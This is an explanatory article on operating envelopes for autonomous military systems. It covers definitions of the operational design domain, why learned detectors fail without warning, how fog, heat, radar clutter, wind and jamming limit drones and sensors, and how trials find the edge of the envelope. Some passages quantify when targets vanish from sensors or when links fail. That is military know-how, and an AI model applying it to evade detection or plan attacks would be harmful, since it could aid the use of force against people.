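# Operating envelopes for autonomous military systems: environmental limits, mission planning and when AI judges better than a human operator

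## What an operating envelope is, and what it means for a machine to judge better

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which tests or experience have shown that a system performs acceptably at a stated task. The idea comes from aviation. Engineers now apply it to drones, uncrewed boats, ground robots, and software that picks out vehicles in sensor images or proposes plans to a commander. For a military unit, the envelope affects ordinary decisions, such as whether to launch this morning, what to do when fog comes in, or how far to trust a detection. It also affects the harder decision of whether the person or the machine should make a particular judgement in that day's conditions.

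The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects in development, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The radio station's article describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, the US congressional watchdog. The reviewers surveyed ten officials, each working on a different weapon or tool for tasks such as identifying targets, processing surveillance and supporting tactical decisions. Six said their teams had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

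### From the flight envelope to a wider one

In its simplest form, a flight envelope is a region on a chart of altitude against Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's true airspeed to the local speed of sound. The aircraft must work properly at every point inside the region, and flying outside it is usually dangerous. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) shows a typical envelope as an irregular hexagon. The permitted speed depends on the altitude, so separate limits on speed and altitude would describe the wrong shape.

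When a crew is on board, two numbers can describe much of the envelope, because the chart shows whether the airframe can fly and the crew does the looking and deciding. Once software takes over some of that work, the envelope must also include anything that degrades its ability to see and decide. Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters into environmental ones (wind, rain, ice, dust and, for cameras, brightness, contrast and blur), operational ones (altitude, speed, pitch and roll) and the health of the system itself, such as whether it must keep working with a failed sensor.

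The operating envelope of a military system must also cover terrain, clutter and enemy action. Terrain can hide a target or block a radio link. Clutter, meaning background objects that resemble or mask the target, differs between a desert and a town. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, lists degraded communications, jamming, decoys, spoofing (sending false signals) and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of weapon failure. Unlike the weather, an enemy can exploit a system's weaknesses. An opponent who learns that a detector misses vehicles under netting will put up netting, so the chance of meeting a bad condition depends partly on how badly the system handles it.

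In *Bounded Autonomy*, the human-factors researcher Schraagen generalises from this dependence, arguing that no system is unconditionally autonomous. Each can keep functioning only within some range of weather, terrain, enemy operations and available time, and people set its task and constraints. He also cites the safety researcher David Woods's warning that almost anything is easy to demonstrate under sufficiently idealised conditions.

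### Operational domain, design domain and envelope

The *operational domain* covers all the conditions a system may meet in use. The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions the developer declares the system is meant for. The *operating envelope* is the set of conditions in which evidence shows that the system performs acceptably.

The term ODD comes from the car industry. The standard wording, which the engineering body SAE wrote and which appears in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), refers to the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that this wording leaves "operating conditions" undefined and does not relate the ODD to the wider operational domain. Shakeri's remedy is to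 treat the ODD as a subset of the operational domain and to specify it as a list of statements, each of which is true or false at a given time and place. For a simple automated car the list might be:

- road type = motorway
- pedestrian present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

All three must hold. A pedestrian who walks onto the carriageway takes the car out of its ODD, although nothing about the car has changed. The list also belongs to one particular vehicle, since a different set of sensors would call for different statements. (Usage varies: aviation engineers tend to reserve "operational domain" for the conditions in which a product is required to work, and they sometimes design a component for a larger region to gain a margin.)

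A declared ODD can be larger than the region the evidence supports. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a learned component that assists an aircraft during take-off. Its specification covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. The engineers find too little take-off data from below sea level to train a model, so they restrict the model to sea level and higher. Heavy cargo aircraft, however, often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so the component could be used at speeds above its specified limit.

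| Region | Speed (Mach) | Altitude (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| What use may bring, cargo aircraft included | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 |
| What the specification declares | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 |
| What the training data support | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 |

No model covers about 8 per cent of the declared altitude range, so another part of the component has to recognise and handle take-offs there. Even the last row is only a candidate for the envelope, because the training data make good performance there plausible but trials still have to confirm it.

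Combinations of conditions create a second gap. Suppose a developer declares that a drone's vehicle detector works by day and at dusk, in clear air, rain and dust, which makes six combinations. If the trials covered all three air conditions by day but only clear air at dusk, the evidence supports four of the six. The developer can still truthfully say that the trials included dusk, rain and dust. Ten conditions that each take two values make 1,024 combinations, and a trial programme will leave most of them untested.

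### Why a learned model can fail without warning

An engineer writes the rule in a conventional program, whereas a learned model's rule is inferred from data by a training process. To build a vehicle detector, people collect many images and label each one "tank", "truck" or "car". The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers, often many millions of them. The training program feeds in an image, compares the formula's output with the human label, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over all the training images. Engineers then test the model on images they kept out of training.

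This procedure does not force the model to use the features a person would use. If every tank in the collection stood on sand, the model may learn to treat sand as evidence of a tank. Testing on the held-back images will not reveal the problem if those images came from the same desert. An input unlike the training and test data is called *out-of-distribution*, and good scores on familiar data are weak evidence that the model will handle such an input correctly.

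The absence of a warning has a simple mechanical cause. Many classifiers end by converting a raw score $z_k$ for each label into a share,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the shares always add up to one across the labels the developer chose. Show the detector a tractor, and some label must still come top. If the raw scores happen to be 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for car, the display reads "tank, 94 per cent". That figure compares tank with truck and car. It carries no information about whether the model has ever met anything like a tractor. An aircraft near the edge of its flight envelope will often shake before it stalls, and a plain classifier has no equivalent. Designers can add one, with varying success.

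Kaakai and colleagues distinguish several ways in which data can be wrong for a model. An *outlier* lies outside the declared limits, so a simple range check can catch it. If the altitude reads below zero, for example, the software gives no answer. An *inlier*, in their usage, is an erroneous value that falls inside the limits, for instance because someone confused feet with metres, and it is hard to tell from good data. A *novelty* passes every check because the declared limits leave out a relevant parameter. For example, the light, range and weather may all be within limits, but snow covers the ground and nobody thought to make ground cover a parameter. The system is then inside its declared ODD but outside the conditions its training prepared it for.

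Some parts of war seem more novel in this sense than others. Schraagen quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who holds that AI depends on large-scale data and stable collective judgements, and that war destroys both. This seems too strong as a blanket claim. Schraagen also mentions reports of drones in Ukraine that identify and attack military objects on their own, and the shape of a hull or a coastline changes slowly even in wartime. Lindsay's claim is more persuasive for judgements about what an enemy intends, because there are few past examples and the enemy has reason to depart from them.

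One precaution is to keep the model fixed after its trials, because test results describe only the version tested, and a model that keeps learning in service gradually becomes a different one. The UK's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), recommends this for early applications, along with training on large, high-quality datasets and use within a defined ODD. Battlefield conditions can still change after the model is fixed.

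### What "autonomous" means for a weapon

Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The machine may still search for, track and identify targets, rank those the operator has selected, and time the shot. This category includes homing missiles that lock on after launch. An *autonomous* weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let the operator step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The 2023 text dropped the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, but it defines an operator as a person.

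The phrase "specific target group" is important in deciding whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous. It covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives the example of a drone swarm launched at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous. The White House has ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the wording may change.

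Academic writers more often speak of a human *in the loop*, who must decide before the weapon attacks, or *on the loop*, who watches and can stop it. In the loop roughly matches the semi-autonomous category, and on the loop matches the operator-supervised one. The same hardware can fall under either. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, as having an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop.

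None of the three categories depends on AI. Schraagen points to Phalanx and Goalkeeper, naval guns from the 1970s that shoot down incoming threats automatically. They use no AI but still meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. The categories also don't indicate how well a system chooses.

Many autonomous military systems, probably most, are not weapons. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, such as navigation software, mine-hunting robots, resupply vehicles and reconnaissance drones. These systems also have operating envelopes, and their errors can still lead to the use of force. For example, an operator may fire on a vehicle because a reconnaissance system mislabelled it.

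### Where the system works, and who should judge there

Whether a system works in given conditions is an absolute question, which compares performance with a standard. Who should make a given judgement there is a relative one, which compares the machine with the person who would otherwise decide. The answers can diverge in both directions. Suppose the standard is that 90 per cent of vehicle identifications are correct. In clear daylight the machine reaches 94 per cent and an experienced analyst 98, so the machine is inside its envelope and the analyst is still the better judge. In haze at dusk the machine manages 80 per cent and the analyst 60. The machine is now outside its envelope and better than the human, and the sensible course may be to rely on neither and wait for another sensor. (The figures are invented, and a single percentage hides the difference between a miss and a false alarm,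 which can have very different costs.)

The daylight case can arise even when every physical limit is met. The drone has battery to spare, the picture is sharp and the link is strong, but the operator has heard over the radio that a friendly convoy is on that road. The naval guns have the same weakness. They engage whatever matches a preset profile of features such as speed and angle of approach, so they will also destroy a friendly object that matches. The sensor and the gun have both worked as designed, but the system lacked a fact that its sensor could not supply.

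Often, the judgement that matters also goes beyond detection. Schraagen gives the example of a driver who has priority but gives way to a cyclist approaching at speed and avoiding eye contact, because of what the cyclist seems about to do. Detecting the cyclist is not enough to make that decision. Similarly, a system may reliably recognise a rifle in all the lighting conditions covered by its tests, but be unable to tell whether the man holding it is attacking, standing guard or surrendering. An operating envelope established for recognising rifles therefore does not cover judging what the man is doing.

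For this reason, it is more useful to decide what to delegate for each judgement than for a whole machine. A *delegation rule* states which judgements the machine makes, which the human makes, and under what conditions. For example, a drone might hold its course and flag vehicles by itself, while the operator decides which vehicles are hostile.

The operator has limits too, and the machine has to be compared with the operator who will actually be there. Schraagen, drawing on research by the engineer Mica Endsley, reports that the better the automation, the less likely people are to take over from it successfully when they have to. An analyst who scores 98 per cent with a clear picture and time to study it may do far worse when an alarm sounds and they have to take over with only seconds to decide.

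## Physical calculation: how weather and surroundings limit sensors, vehicles and links

Engineers can work out much of an operating envelope before a system leaves the ground. They can use textbook physics to calculate the distance at which fog hides a truck, the headwind that stops a drone from getting home, and the height below which a ridge cuts its radio link. For optical sensors, *Atmospheric Effects on Electro-optics*, a US Air Force text for weather forecasters, divides the calculation into three steps: start with the contrast between target and background, estimate how the atmosphere affects the image on its way to the aircraft, and use a computer to calculate the sensor's performance.

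*Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guide for builders of automated cars, separates conditions that limit what a car can perceive, such as low sun shining into a camera, from conditions that limit how reliably it can act, such as ice, which lengthens its stopping distance. A military system that relies on a radio link or satellite navigation must also stay where those signals reach it.

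### Fog and the visibility formula

Fog droplets scatter light from the target away from the camera, and they scatter daylight into the camera's line of sight. Meteorologists call this added light *airlight*. It brightens a distant dark truck until the truck matches the sky behind it. *Contrast* is the difference in brightness between an object and its background, divided by the brightness of the background. WMO's *Measurement of Visibility*, the World Meteorological Organization's guide to the subject, gives the law that Koschmieder established in 1924 for an object against the horizon sky:

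$$C(x) = C_0\, e^{-\sigma x}$$

Here $C_0$ is the contrast from close up, $x$ is the distance, and $\sigma$ is the *extinction coefficient*, which measures how quickly the air removes light from a beam. Koschmieder put the smallest contrast the eye can detect at 2 per cent. If the visibility $V$ is the distance at which a black object fades to that level, then $0.02 = e^{-\sigma V}$, and taking logarithms gives

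$$\sigma = \frac{3.912}{V}.$$

At a visibility of 1 km, $\sigma$ is 3.912 per kilometre, and a target 500 m away keeps $e^{-1.956}$, or about 14 per cent, of its contrast. A black truck on the skyline starts with full contrast, so it is still plain to see. A camouflaged truck that starts at 10 per cent ends up at 1.4 per cent, below the 2 per cent threshold. At a visibility of 200 m, $\sigma$ rises to 19.56 per kilometre, and a target at the same distance keeps $e^{-9.78}$, or less than a hundredth of one per cent, of its contrast.

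The constant depends on how one defines visibility. WMO reports proposed thresholds from 0.8 per cent to 20 per cent and adopts 5 per cent for official use, partly because a runway marking stands out less from the ground around it than a black object does from the sky. The automatic sensors in Met Office's *How we measure visibility* also use a 5 per cent definition. With that definition the constant is about 3, and the answers change:

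| Visibility | Contrast kept at 500 m (2% definition) | Contrast kept at 500 m (5% definition) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 68% | 74% |
| 2 km | 38% | 47% |
| 1 km | 14% | 22% |
| 500 m | 2% | 5% |
| 200 m | 0.006% | 0.06% |

A planner who puts an official visibility reading into the 3.912 formula will therefore be somewhat too cautious. For a drone that looks at targets against the ground, however, the formula overestimates contrast. Ground is usually darker than the horizon sky, so airlight brightens the background as well as the target, and contrast falls faster with distance. If the ground is a quarter as bright as the sky, the 14 per cent in the example drops to about 4 per cent.

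Lee and Shang (2016) argue in *Visibility* that the formula works for identifying fine detail but not for detecting large objects at a few hundred metres. The formula treats all scattered light as lost, but droplets deflect some light only slightly, and much of that light still reaches the eye from the direction of a large object. In their example, a 6-metre boat 100 m away in fog spans about 200 times the smallest angle the eye can resolve. An operator may therefore notice something on the road well before they can tell whether it is a tank or a truck.

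### Heat, radar and sound

An infrared camera forms its image from heat, so it works at night. At longer wavelengths it can also penetrate some smoke that blocks visible light, although it resolves less detail. The target must be warmer or cooler than its background to show up. The U.S. Army field manual *Battlefield Weather Effects* explains that metal usually warms and cools faster than soil and vegetation. A parked tank is hotter than its surroundings in the sun and colder at night, so twice a day the two temperatures cross and the tank fades from the image. This *thermal crossover* lasts a few seconds in bright sunshine and several minutes under cloud.

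If the camera needs a temperature difference of at least $\delta$ between target and background, and that difference changes at a rate $r$, the target stays hidden for a time $2\delta/r$. For illustration, a sensitivity of 0.1 °C and a rate of 1 °C per minute give 12 seconds, but if cloud slows the rate to 0.05 °C per minute, the time rises to four minutes. Wind, humidity and rain also bring the temperatures together, though a running engine stays hot and may stand out better in the rain. Changes in the background can also cause false alarms. Peck, in *Thermal Variation in Vegetated or Snow-Covered Background Scenes*, used a field experiment to work out when changes in heat from the ground are likely to trigger infrared intrusion alarms.

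Fog hardly affects a radar with a wavelength of a few centimetres, because the droplets are tiny by comparison. Raindrops are larger, so they weaken the pulse and send back echoes. For drops much smaller than the wavelength, the strength of the echo varies with the inverse fourth power of the wavelength, so halving the wavelength makes the echo from the same shower sixteen times stronger. This is a problem for small drones, which have room only for small antennas and so tend to carry short-wavelength radars. The ground and the sea also return echoes, known as clutter. Radars filter out clutter by its Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by movement towards or away from the radar. A hovering drone, or a vehicle driving straight across the beam, produces almost no shift, so the filter may remove it along with the clutter.

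In sonar, the main difficulty is that sound doesn't travel in straight lines. It moves at about 1,520 m/s in seawater at 20 °C and 1,490 m/s at 10 °C, and it bends towards the slower water. Snell's law, the rule that also governs light entering glass, gives the angle. A nearly level beam that passes from the warm layer into the cold one turns downward by

$$\theta = \arccos\!\left(\frac{1490}{1520}\right) \approx 11^\circ,$$

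and then drops about 200 m for every kilometre it travels. A submarine just below the boundary can sit in a zone that the beam passes under. For mine-hunting, the seabed is often the bigger limit. Rocks return mine-like echoes, sand ripples break up the acoustic shadow that gives a mine away, and a mine can sink into soft mud.

### Wind, cold and waves

A drone's airspeed $v$ is its speed through the air, so a headwind $w$ slows it over the ground. The time to fly a distance $d$ into the wind and come back with it is

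$$t = \frac{d}{v-w} + \frac{d}{v+w} = \frac{2dv}{v^2 - w^2}.$$

A drone with an airspeed of 20 m/s can fly to a target 10 km away and back in 17 minutes in still air. With a headwind on the way out and a tailwind on the way home, the trip takes 22 minutes in a 10 m/s wind and 38 minutes in a 15 m/s wind, because the tailwind saves less time than the headwind adds. If the battery lasts 30 minutes, the wind limit is about 13 m/s for this mission and 17 m/s for a target 5 km away, so a single wind limit on a data sheet can't be right for both.

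Thin air reduces a drone's lift, which is proportional to air density and to the square of airspeed. At 3,000 m the standard density is 74 per cent of its sea-level value, so a fixed-wing drone must fly about 16 per cent faster to carry the same load. The ideal power that a quadcopter needs to hover rises by the same proportion. Hot weather thins the air further.

Icing is more abrupt. Droplets in cloud and fog can stay liquid below freezing and then freeze when they hit a wing or propeller. The ice adds weight, but its rough shape often does more harm by reducing lift and increasing drag. Cold also raises a lithium battery's internal resistance, so the voltage sags when the motors draw a heavy current, and the low-voltage cut-off may trigger while charge remains.

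Wave height alone is a poor guide to whether a small uncrewed boat can operate. Waves whose period matches the boat's natural roll period can make it roll further than taller waves with a different period. A low-mounted camera loses its view each time the boat drops into a trough. The mother ship's crew may also be unable to launch or recover the boat in seas that it could ride out.

### Ridges and jammers

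Most short-range control links need a clear line between the two antennas. Suppose the operator's antenna stands 2 m above the ground and a 60-metre ridge lies 2 km away. By similar triangles, a drone 6 km out must fly higher than

$$2 + (60 - 2)\times\frac{6}{2} = 176 \text{ m}$$

to stay in view. (Radio waves bend a little over a ridge but also need some clearance above it, so in practice the link fades over a band of heights.) With a terrain map, a planner can repeat this calculation for every point on the route.

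Planners can also partly calculate interference with satellite navigation. The signals come from satellites about 20,000 km up and arrive with a power of roughly $10^{-16}$ watts. An unobstructed one-watt jammer 10 km away delivers more than ten thousand times as much. Receivers can reject much of this because the true signal follows a known code, but the jamming power they receive quadruples each time the distance halves. A planner can calculate how close the drone may come to a given jammer, but usually doesn't know where the enemy has put it.

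### Why separate limits overstate the envelope

Each of these calculations assumes that all other conditions are favourable, so a mission can pass each one and still fail when conditions combine. In a 12 m/s wind, the drone above needs 26 minutes for the 10 km mission, within the 30 that its battery allows. On a cold, still day the battery lasts only 24 minutes, but the trip takes just 17. If the day is both cold and windy, the trip takes 26 minutes and the battery runs out two minutes before the drone gets home.

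If low cloud or fog hides the ground from anything above 100 m, the drone has to descend to 100 m, and behind the same ridge it then loses its link 3.4 km out instead of at 6 km or beyond. Nearer the ground, trees, buildings and slopes make the wind more turbulent, so the drone uses more energy to hold its course and the camera shakes more. Ice may also form on the drone if the air is below freezing. A ground robot moving at 10 m/s needs about 7 m to brake on a dry road and about 50 m on ice. It can stop in time on ice in clear air, but if fog lets it recognise obstacles only 30 m away, it can stop in time only on a dry road.

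A table that gives one limit for each condition overstates the envelope because it ignores their combined effects, just as separate limits on speed and altitude misrepresent an aircraft's flight envelope. Multiplying all the penalties together would also be wrong, because some conditions offset each other. For example, a ridge that blocks a drone's link can also shield it from a jammer. The only safe method is to calculate the limits for the combination of conditions that the mission will encounter.

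Designers also need a way to check for missing conditions. Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024), in *Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design*, offer a taxonomy for this purpose that covers land and air systems. They found that existing lists of conditions mostly served road vehicles and did not suit the drone in their case study. Their taxonomy divides the surroundings into natural and man-made, and lists moving things, fixed things and sources of interference under each. It then grades environments from A (ideal) to E (extremely challenging) by criteria such as lighting, weather and geography. The paper prints no thresholds between the grades and refers readers to an online repository for the full taxonomy.

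The list is probably more useful than the grades, because the same conditions affect each sensor differently. A foggy noon may be close to E for a drone with a camera and close to A for a ground radar, while a clear dawn can be easy for the camera and bad for a thermal sight. Hawkins warns that no published list of conditions is guaranteed to be complete, and he suggests starting with coarse categories and adding detail where a condition turns out to affect the vehicle.

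### Learned detectors in bad weather

The visibility formula gives the contrast that reaches the lens, but its 2 per cent threshold applies to the human eye. A learned detector has no fixed threshold, so researchers have to measure how it performs. Early benchmarks added computer-generated noise, blur and weather to photographs. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and a colleague published in 2019, did this to test image classifiers, and Michaelis and colleagues soon did the same for object detectors.

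In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a set of American driving scenes, and tested them on about 3,100 road images from another set, ACDC, taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. They scored the detectors by *mean average precision* (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and combines *precision*, the share of reported objects that are real, with *recall*, the share of real objects that the detector reports. Compared with clear daylight, the score fell by 0 to 3 per cent in fog, 16 to 24 per cent in snow, 19 to 35 per cent in rain and 50 to 63 per cent at night.

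At night, the detection of people got worse mainly because the detectors missed more of them. The detector that performed best in clear weather found 55 per cent of people by day but 36 per cent at night, while the share of its reports of people that were correct barely changed, from about 75 to 74 per cent. The results for large vehicles look worse, with losses of 73 to 91 per cent for trucks at night, but the night images contain only 22 trucks. The very small loss in fog also needs caution because the clear and bad-weather images come from different datasets, so differences in streets and cameras also affect the comparison.

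Mahin and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely a detector's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For the three YOLO detectors, the average gap between the two stayed below 3 percentage points in all conditions. For DETR, which has a different architecture, it grew from 44 points in clear weather to 58 at night. The measure covers only the objects a detector reports, so a well-calibrated detector can still miss pedestrians.

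A commander would also want to know how many vehicles the system will miss at the confidence setting it uses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that mAP does not show this, because it averages over many confidence settings. Real test images are also scarce. Foggy Driving, a well-known fog dataset, has 101 images.

Synthetic fog avoids the shortage and keeps everything else in the picture the same. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, added ten levels of fog to Anti-UAV300, a collection of videos of drones filmed from the ground. They trained one detector on clear images and another, with the same architecture, on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones. The table gives both detectors' scores on a stricter form of mAP, which also rewards placing the box accurately around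 the drone.

| Fog setting | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 (lightest) | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.08 | 0.122 | 0.437 |
| 0.10 | 0.066 | 0.365 |
| 0.14 (heaviest) | 0.022 | 0.093 |

The detector trained on clear images lost a third of its score at the lightest fog setting and 96 per cent at the heaviest. Again, the main problem was missed drones. By the third-lightest setting, recall had fallen from 92 to 38 per cent, although the boxes the detector still drew were about as well placed as before. Testing only in clear air and thick fog would not have shown how early the decline begins. The exact figures are less certain, because the software put the densest fog in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were. With the fog spread evenly, the loss at the heaviest setting was about 80 per cent.

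In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) used estimated distances within each scene to generate fog, and also found that missed detections were the main cause of the decline in performance. Training on foggy images gave the most consistent improvement. Haze-removal software helped most when the detector had trained only on clear images, and making images look better did not necessarily improve detection as much.

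Such results can rarely be plotted on the same chart as the visibility formula, because most fog settings cannot be converted to metres of visibility. Foggy Cityscapes, an earlier driving dataset, is an exception because it measures distance in metres, and its thickest setting of 0.02 corresponds to a visibility of about 200 m. Pouladi and colleagues use settings from 0.4 to 3.6 on a relative scale of distance and warn that numbers from different studies are not comparable. The settings in the table above cannot be converted to metres either.

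Even a perfect conversion could not fully predict a detector's performance, because calculations about the atmosphere do not account for the detector's training data. Levy Birkental and colleagues trained two detectors on different data and gave them the same images at the 0.08 setting. Because of the difference in training data, one scored 0.122 and the other 0.437.

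## Testing: how trials find the edge of the envelope

Testers can use physics to predict how much contrast reaches a drone's camera, but they need trials to measure how well a learned detector uses it. They cannot try every condition. Suppose five things affect how well a detector recognises vehicles: range, visibility, light, ground cover and camouflage. If each takes three values, such as day, dusk and night for light, there are $3^5 = 243$ combinations.

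One success in each combination would prove little, because the next attempt might fail. Suppose the standard is 95 per cent reliability, and the tester wants to be 95 per cent confident that the system meets it. The tester then needs a run of successes so long that a system with exactly 95 per cent reliability would have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing it:

$$0.95^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

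That means 59 trials without a failure, or 93 if the tester allows one failure. Testing all 243 combinations 59 times each takes 14,337 trials, about two years' work at 20 trials a day. Even a detector that is 99 per cent reliable has only a 55 per cent chance of completing 59 trials without a failure, so it would miss the standard in about 109 of the 243 combinations by chance.

Real systems face far more than five conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists nine or more for weather alone and estimates that the full set could easily produce billions to trillions of combinations. Twenty conditions with three values each make 3.5 billion. According to the guidebook, repeating the same conditions adds little to *coverage*, the range of conditions in which testers understand the system. Coverage matters more for autonomous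 systems because they have no human operator to notice unusual conditions and adjust the machine, so testers have to check that the machine can make those adjustments itself.

### Varying conditions together

*Design of experiments* is a branch of statistics used to get more information from each trial by changing several conditions at once, according to a plan. Statisticians call the conditions *factors* and their values *levels*. Testers run trials at some combinations of levels, then fit a formula that predicts the success rate at every combination.

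The obvious alternative, changing one factor at a time, can mislead badly. Suppose the detector's true success rates are as follows (the figures are invented):

| Range | Clear air | Haze |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 98% | 97% |
| 1,500 m | 88% | 38% |

A tester who starts at 500 m in clear air, then adds haze, then returns to clear air and increases the range, will measure 98, 97 and 88 per cent. The tester could not predict from these results that haze and long range together give 38 per cent. Haze does little harm at short range but a great deal at long range, and statisticians call this kind of dependence between factors an *interaction*.

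A formula that fits the table is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 4 - 0.5h - 2d - 2hd$$

where $p$ is the success rate, $h$ is 0 in clear air and 1 in haze, and $d$ is the distance beyond 500 m in kilometres. The logarithm on the left keeps $p$ between 0 and 1, and the last term is the interaction. In a real programme, software would choose the four numbers that best match the recorded successes and failures.

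If the requirement is 90 per cent, the left-hand side must be at least $\ln 9 = 2.197$. Solving for $d$ gives an envelope edge of about 1,400 m in clear air and 830 m in haze. Without the interaction term, the formula would give an edge of 1,150 m in haze, where the detector actually succeeds only 71 per cent of the time.

The four numbers are estimates, so the position of the edge is uncertain. A cautious tester draws the edge where the lower end of the confidence interval for $p$ crosses 90 per cent, which makes the envelope smaller. More trials near the edge narrow the interval and usually allow the tester to move the edge outwards, so the envelope can grow without any change to the system.

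If all five factors can be measured on numerical scales, a formula with a curve for each factor and every two-factor interaction has 21 coefficients. Estimating these takes far fewer trials than estimating 243 separate success rates, because each trial helps to estimate the whole formula. However, the method assumes that performance changes smoothly between the tested points. This is reasonable for range or fog but less safe for camouflage, since a learned detector may cope with one pattern of netting and fail on a similar one.

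J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, argued for these methods in his office's *FY 2013 Annual Report* (2014). He had found that some requirements covered only a few conditions, although the armed services would certainly use the system in others, and that some did not describe the mission at all. In an extreme case, he wrote, a contractor could deliver a P-8A patrol aircraft that met every key requirement but could not find and sink submarines. Gilmore wanted testers to set the conditions deliberately and let operators and the mock enemy react as they would in combat. He called dropping factors to save money "a false economy". He also advised testers to record a measurement instead of a pass or fail where possible, which by his estimate cuts the number of trials by at least half. For the detector, testers could record the distance at which it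 first recognises a truck.

### Getting by with fewer trials

*Pairwise coverage* means choosing a small set of test conditions in which every level of each factor occurs at least once with every level of each other factor. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so there are 90 combinations to cover. A single test condition sets all five factors and so covers ten of them, and 11 well-chosen conditions cover all 90. Running each of the 11 conditions 59 times would take 649 trials instead of 14,337. But the 11 conditions include at most 110 of the 270 possible three-way combinations, so they may well miss a failure that occurs only with haze, snow and netting together.

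Testers can also save trials by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. Suppose a good detector fails 2 per cent of the time and a bad one 10 per cent, and the testers accept a 5 per cent risk of misjudging either. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a standard formula for the number of trials they need if they fix it in advance. With these figures it becomes

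$$n \ge \left(1.645 \times \frac{\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} + \sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90}}{0.10 - 0.02}\right)^2 = 81.9$$

The two square roots measure how much single results vary with a good detector and with a bad one, and 1.645 is the factor for a 5 per cent risk. The testers therefore need 82 trials.

In a *sequential test*, the testers keep a running score instead. Each failure adds $\ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.61$, because a failure is five times as likely with a bad detector as with a good one. Each success changes the score by $\ln(0.90/0.98) = -0.085$. The testers reject the detector when the score reaches 2.94 and accept it at −2.94. A detector that never fails passes after 35 trials, and each failure means it needs about 19 more successes to pass. Two failures in the first five trials are enough to reject it. On average, a good detector passes after a little over 50 trials. The Department of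 Defense recommends sequential testing for autonomous systems, along with Bayesian statistics, which let testers combine earlier knowledge with new results.

### Searching for the edge in simulation

Testers can run most trials on a computer. The Department of Defense advises them to simulate large numbers of conditions, then repeat some of the tests live to check that the results agree.

Its guidebook also recommends software that searches for the edge automatically. Boundary-search tools look for conditions in which the system's output changes rapidly, and outlier tools flag results far from the usual pattern. The simplest boundary search repeatedly halves the range being searched. Suppose the simulated detector meets the requirement in haze at 500 m and misses it at 1,500 m. The program tries 1,000 m, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. After five rounds it has narrowed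 the edge to a band about 31 m wide. With five factors the edge is a surface, so a search program typically fits a rough model as it goes. It places the next runs where the model predicts a rapid change or where the predictions are most uncertain. Testers can then concentrate their live trials near the edge.

Halving works only if there is a single edge. If the detector also fails at 700 m against one kind of background, the search may miss that failure. Programs that vary the light, terrain and sensor noise at random can find some of these gaps. Neither method gives a reliability figure, because halving is designed to find failures and random variation may produce conditions in quite different proportions from those of real missions.

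All this depends on the simulation being right. Suppose it predicts 90 per cent success at a point near the edge, but live trials there give 14 successes out of 20. A system with a true rate of 90 per cent would do that badly in only about one in 90 sets of 20 trials, so the simulation is probably wrong there. Agreement is harder to establish, because 17 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate of 90 per cent but also with 70. The Department of Defense recommends comparing how much simulated and live results vary, as well as their averages. It also warns that tests may become less realistic when a simulation runs faster than real time, because some decision software works properly only at normal speed.

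The US Navy used an uncrewed, remotely controlled ship to test defences against anti-ship missiles, because close-range engagements are too dangerous with a crew on board. Simulations could not reproduce the results of many of these tests, according to the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The live trials revealed critical problems in the combat systems of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships that testers would otherwise have missed.

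### Certifying one task at a time

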